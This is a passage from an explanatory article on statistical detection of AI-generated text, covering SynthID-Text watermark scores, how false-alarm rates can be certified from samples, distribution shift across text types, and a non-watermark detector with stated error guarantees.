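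The mean score loses power because it weights every layer equally. After enough layers, only one token is left in the tournament, and the g-values of all further layers are coin tosses even in marked text. Including these layers increases the random variation in the total without adding evidence. If the first ten layers contain all the evidence, using 40 layers halves the standardized score. A text that averages 5 standard deviations above the unmarked mean with ten layers averages 2.5 with 40, and at α = 0.01 the power falls from over 99 percent to about 57 percent. With the Bayesian score, training can remove the influence of the late layers.

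The researchers exploit this weakness with an attack that adds further tournament layers with g-values unrelated to the original key. They also prove that making 0 and 1 equally likely is the best choice for watermarks with binary g-values. These results concern the test's power, but the false-alarm rate of the mean score remains known for any number of layers because the threshold formula includes m.

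### SynthID in late 2026

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Before introducing it, Google compared user ratings for about 20 million replies with and without the watermark and found no significant difference. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, September 2026) describes SynthID as a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text.

On 7 October 2026, Google launched a public website for checking content, as announced in Kohli's *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). Two descriptions of the site do not include text. According to GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026), users can check images, video and audio, while Romero's *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos.

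The 1 percent false-alarm rate in the 2024 paper was measured on one collection of human answers, so it is not guaranteed for the texts that a school or publisher might check. To guarantee a rate, Google would have to either use one of the scores with a known null distribution or simulate the threshold. It would also have to state how it handles repeats and differences between keys.

### What a sample can certify

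Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n unmarked texts. If its true false-alarm rate is p and the texts are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, this rate is approximately 3/n.

| Unmarked texts without a false alarm | Upper limit for the false-alarm rate |
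|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Finding no false alarms in 10,000 texts is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times one in a million. A university that tested a million honest essays with such a detector could wrongly accuse 300 students. Three million texts are enough to support a limit of one in a million only if none of them causes a false alarm. With one false alarm, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

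Choosing the threshold from the same sample doesn't avoid this limit. If the tester sets it at the highest of 10,000 scores, the next unmarked text still has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it. But the sample is large enough for Google's 1 percent threshold. About 100 of the 10,000 human answers score above it, so the true false-alarm rate for similar texts is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

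A tester could also fit a curve to the highest scores and extend it to rarer ones. This gives a threshold for a false-alarm rate of one in a million, but the tester can't check it against the sample, and a few unusual texts can make the true rate much higher. No such curve would have fitted the Wikipedia article about insects that had a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

The texts also have to be independent. If someone cuts 100 books into 10,000 passages and passages from the same book tend to score alike, the sample may provide little more information than 100 independent texts. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate could then be close to 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

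### When the texts change

The limit of 3/n applies only to texts from the same source as the sample. A threshold that works for English answers on a question forum may be wrong for contracts, poems or Python code. The same problem in images is called cover-source mismatch.

A small shift in scores is enough to cause many false alarms when the target false-alarm rate is low. Suppose scores on forum answers follow a standard normal distribution, while scores on contracts have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2.

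| False-alarm rate on forum answers | False-alarm rate on contracts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001% | 0.02% |

At the lowest rate, the contracts cause about 200 times as many false alarms as intended. A tester who checked 1,000 contracts would probably see no false alarms and so miss the problem.

Dao and colleagues, for example, found excess false alarms for SynthID on Python code. A threshold derived from the key is less vulnerable to this problem, although differences between keys remain.

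A new version of the watermarked model doesn't change unmarked human texts, so an old threshold works as well on them as before. But a trained score may detect fewer of the new model's texts. If the company retrains the score to correct this, it has to set the threshold again.

Dathathri and colleagues report that SynthID-Text works consistently across languages, whereas a detector that doesn't use a watermark did poorly in languages missing from its training data. Meta's researchers found that the Bayesian detector did much worse on unfamiliar text. Both findings may be correct, since Meta had to build its own version of the detector and might have trained it on a narrower collection of text.

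### A detector for unwatermarked AI text

Most AI text detectors look for differences between human and machine writing and need no watermark. They often give a score without a stated false-alarm rate. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a detector that lets the user choose α, with 0.05 as the default. They report that it controls the false-alarm rate, classifies texts more accurately than existing detectors and works for many language models at once.

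Their null hypothesis is that the text comes from the distribution P of human writing, and the alternative is that it comes from a mixture of language models. Both distributions are unknown, so the researchers trained the detector on sample texts. The human samples cover eight domains, including medicine, legislation, news and user reviews. To keep out machine-written text, they used only datasets from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

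The detector builds on earlier methods such as Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how probable a text's words are under a language model, compared with words the model would typically generate. Machine-written texts tend to score higher. But human writing with simple, predictable sentences can also score high, and there is no secret key to randomize its score.

The two kinds of guarantee cover different things.

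| | Watermark test with a key | Detector by Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Author's words are independent of the key | Text comes from the distribution of human writing |
| Source of the null distribution | Randomness of the key | Human texts from before November 2022 |
| Averages over | Possible keys, for any fixed text | Human texts like those in the sample |
| Can detect | Text from models that use the key | Text from many models, with no watermark |

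The detector's guarantee holds only if the human texts being tested resemble the human samples. Essays by schoolchildren are not among the eight domains, and human writing may have changed since 2022 as people have picked up phrases from chatbots. A user also has to choose the right domain. Someone who tries several domains and reports the most suspicious result is running several tests, so the overall false-alarm rate can exceed α.

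False-alarm rates can differ widely between writers even when the average rate is correct. Suppose 90 percent of students have a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and the remaining 10 percent have a rate of 32 percent. The average is exactly the intended 5 percent, but the detector wrongly flags nearly a third of the essays that students in the smaller group wrote without AI. Dathathri and colleagues cite evidence that detectors of this kind can have higher false-alarm rates for non-native speakers.

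A watermark test does not have this problem when averaged over keys. But it can't detect text from a model without the watermark, for which a detector like the one by Zhou and colleagues may be the only option. A university that runs this detector at its default setting should expect it to flag about 50,000 of a million honest essays, provided the essays resemble the sample.
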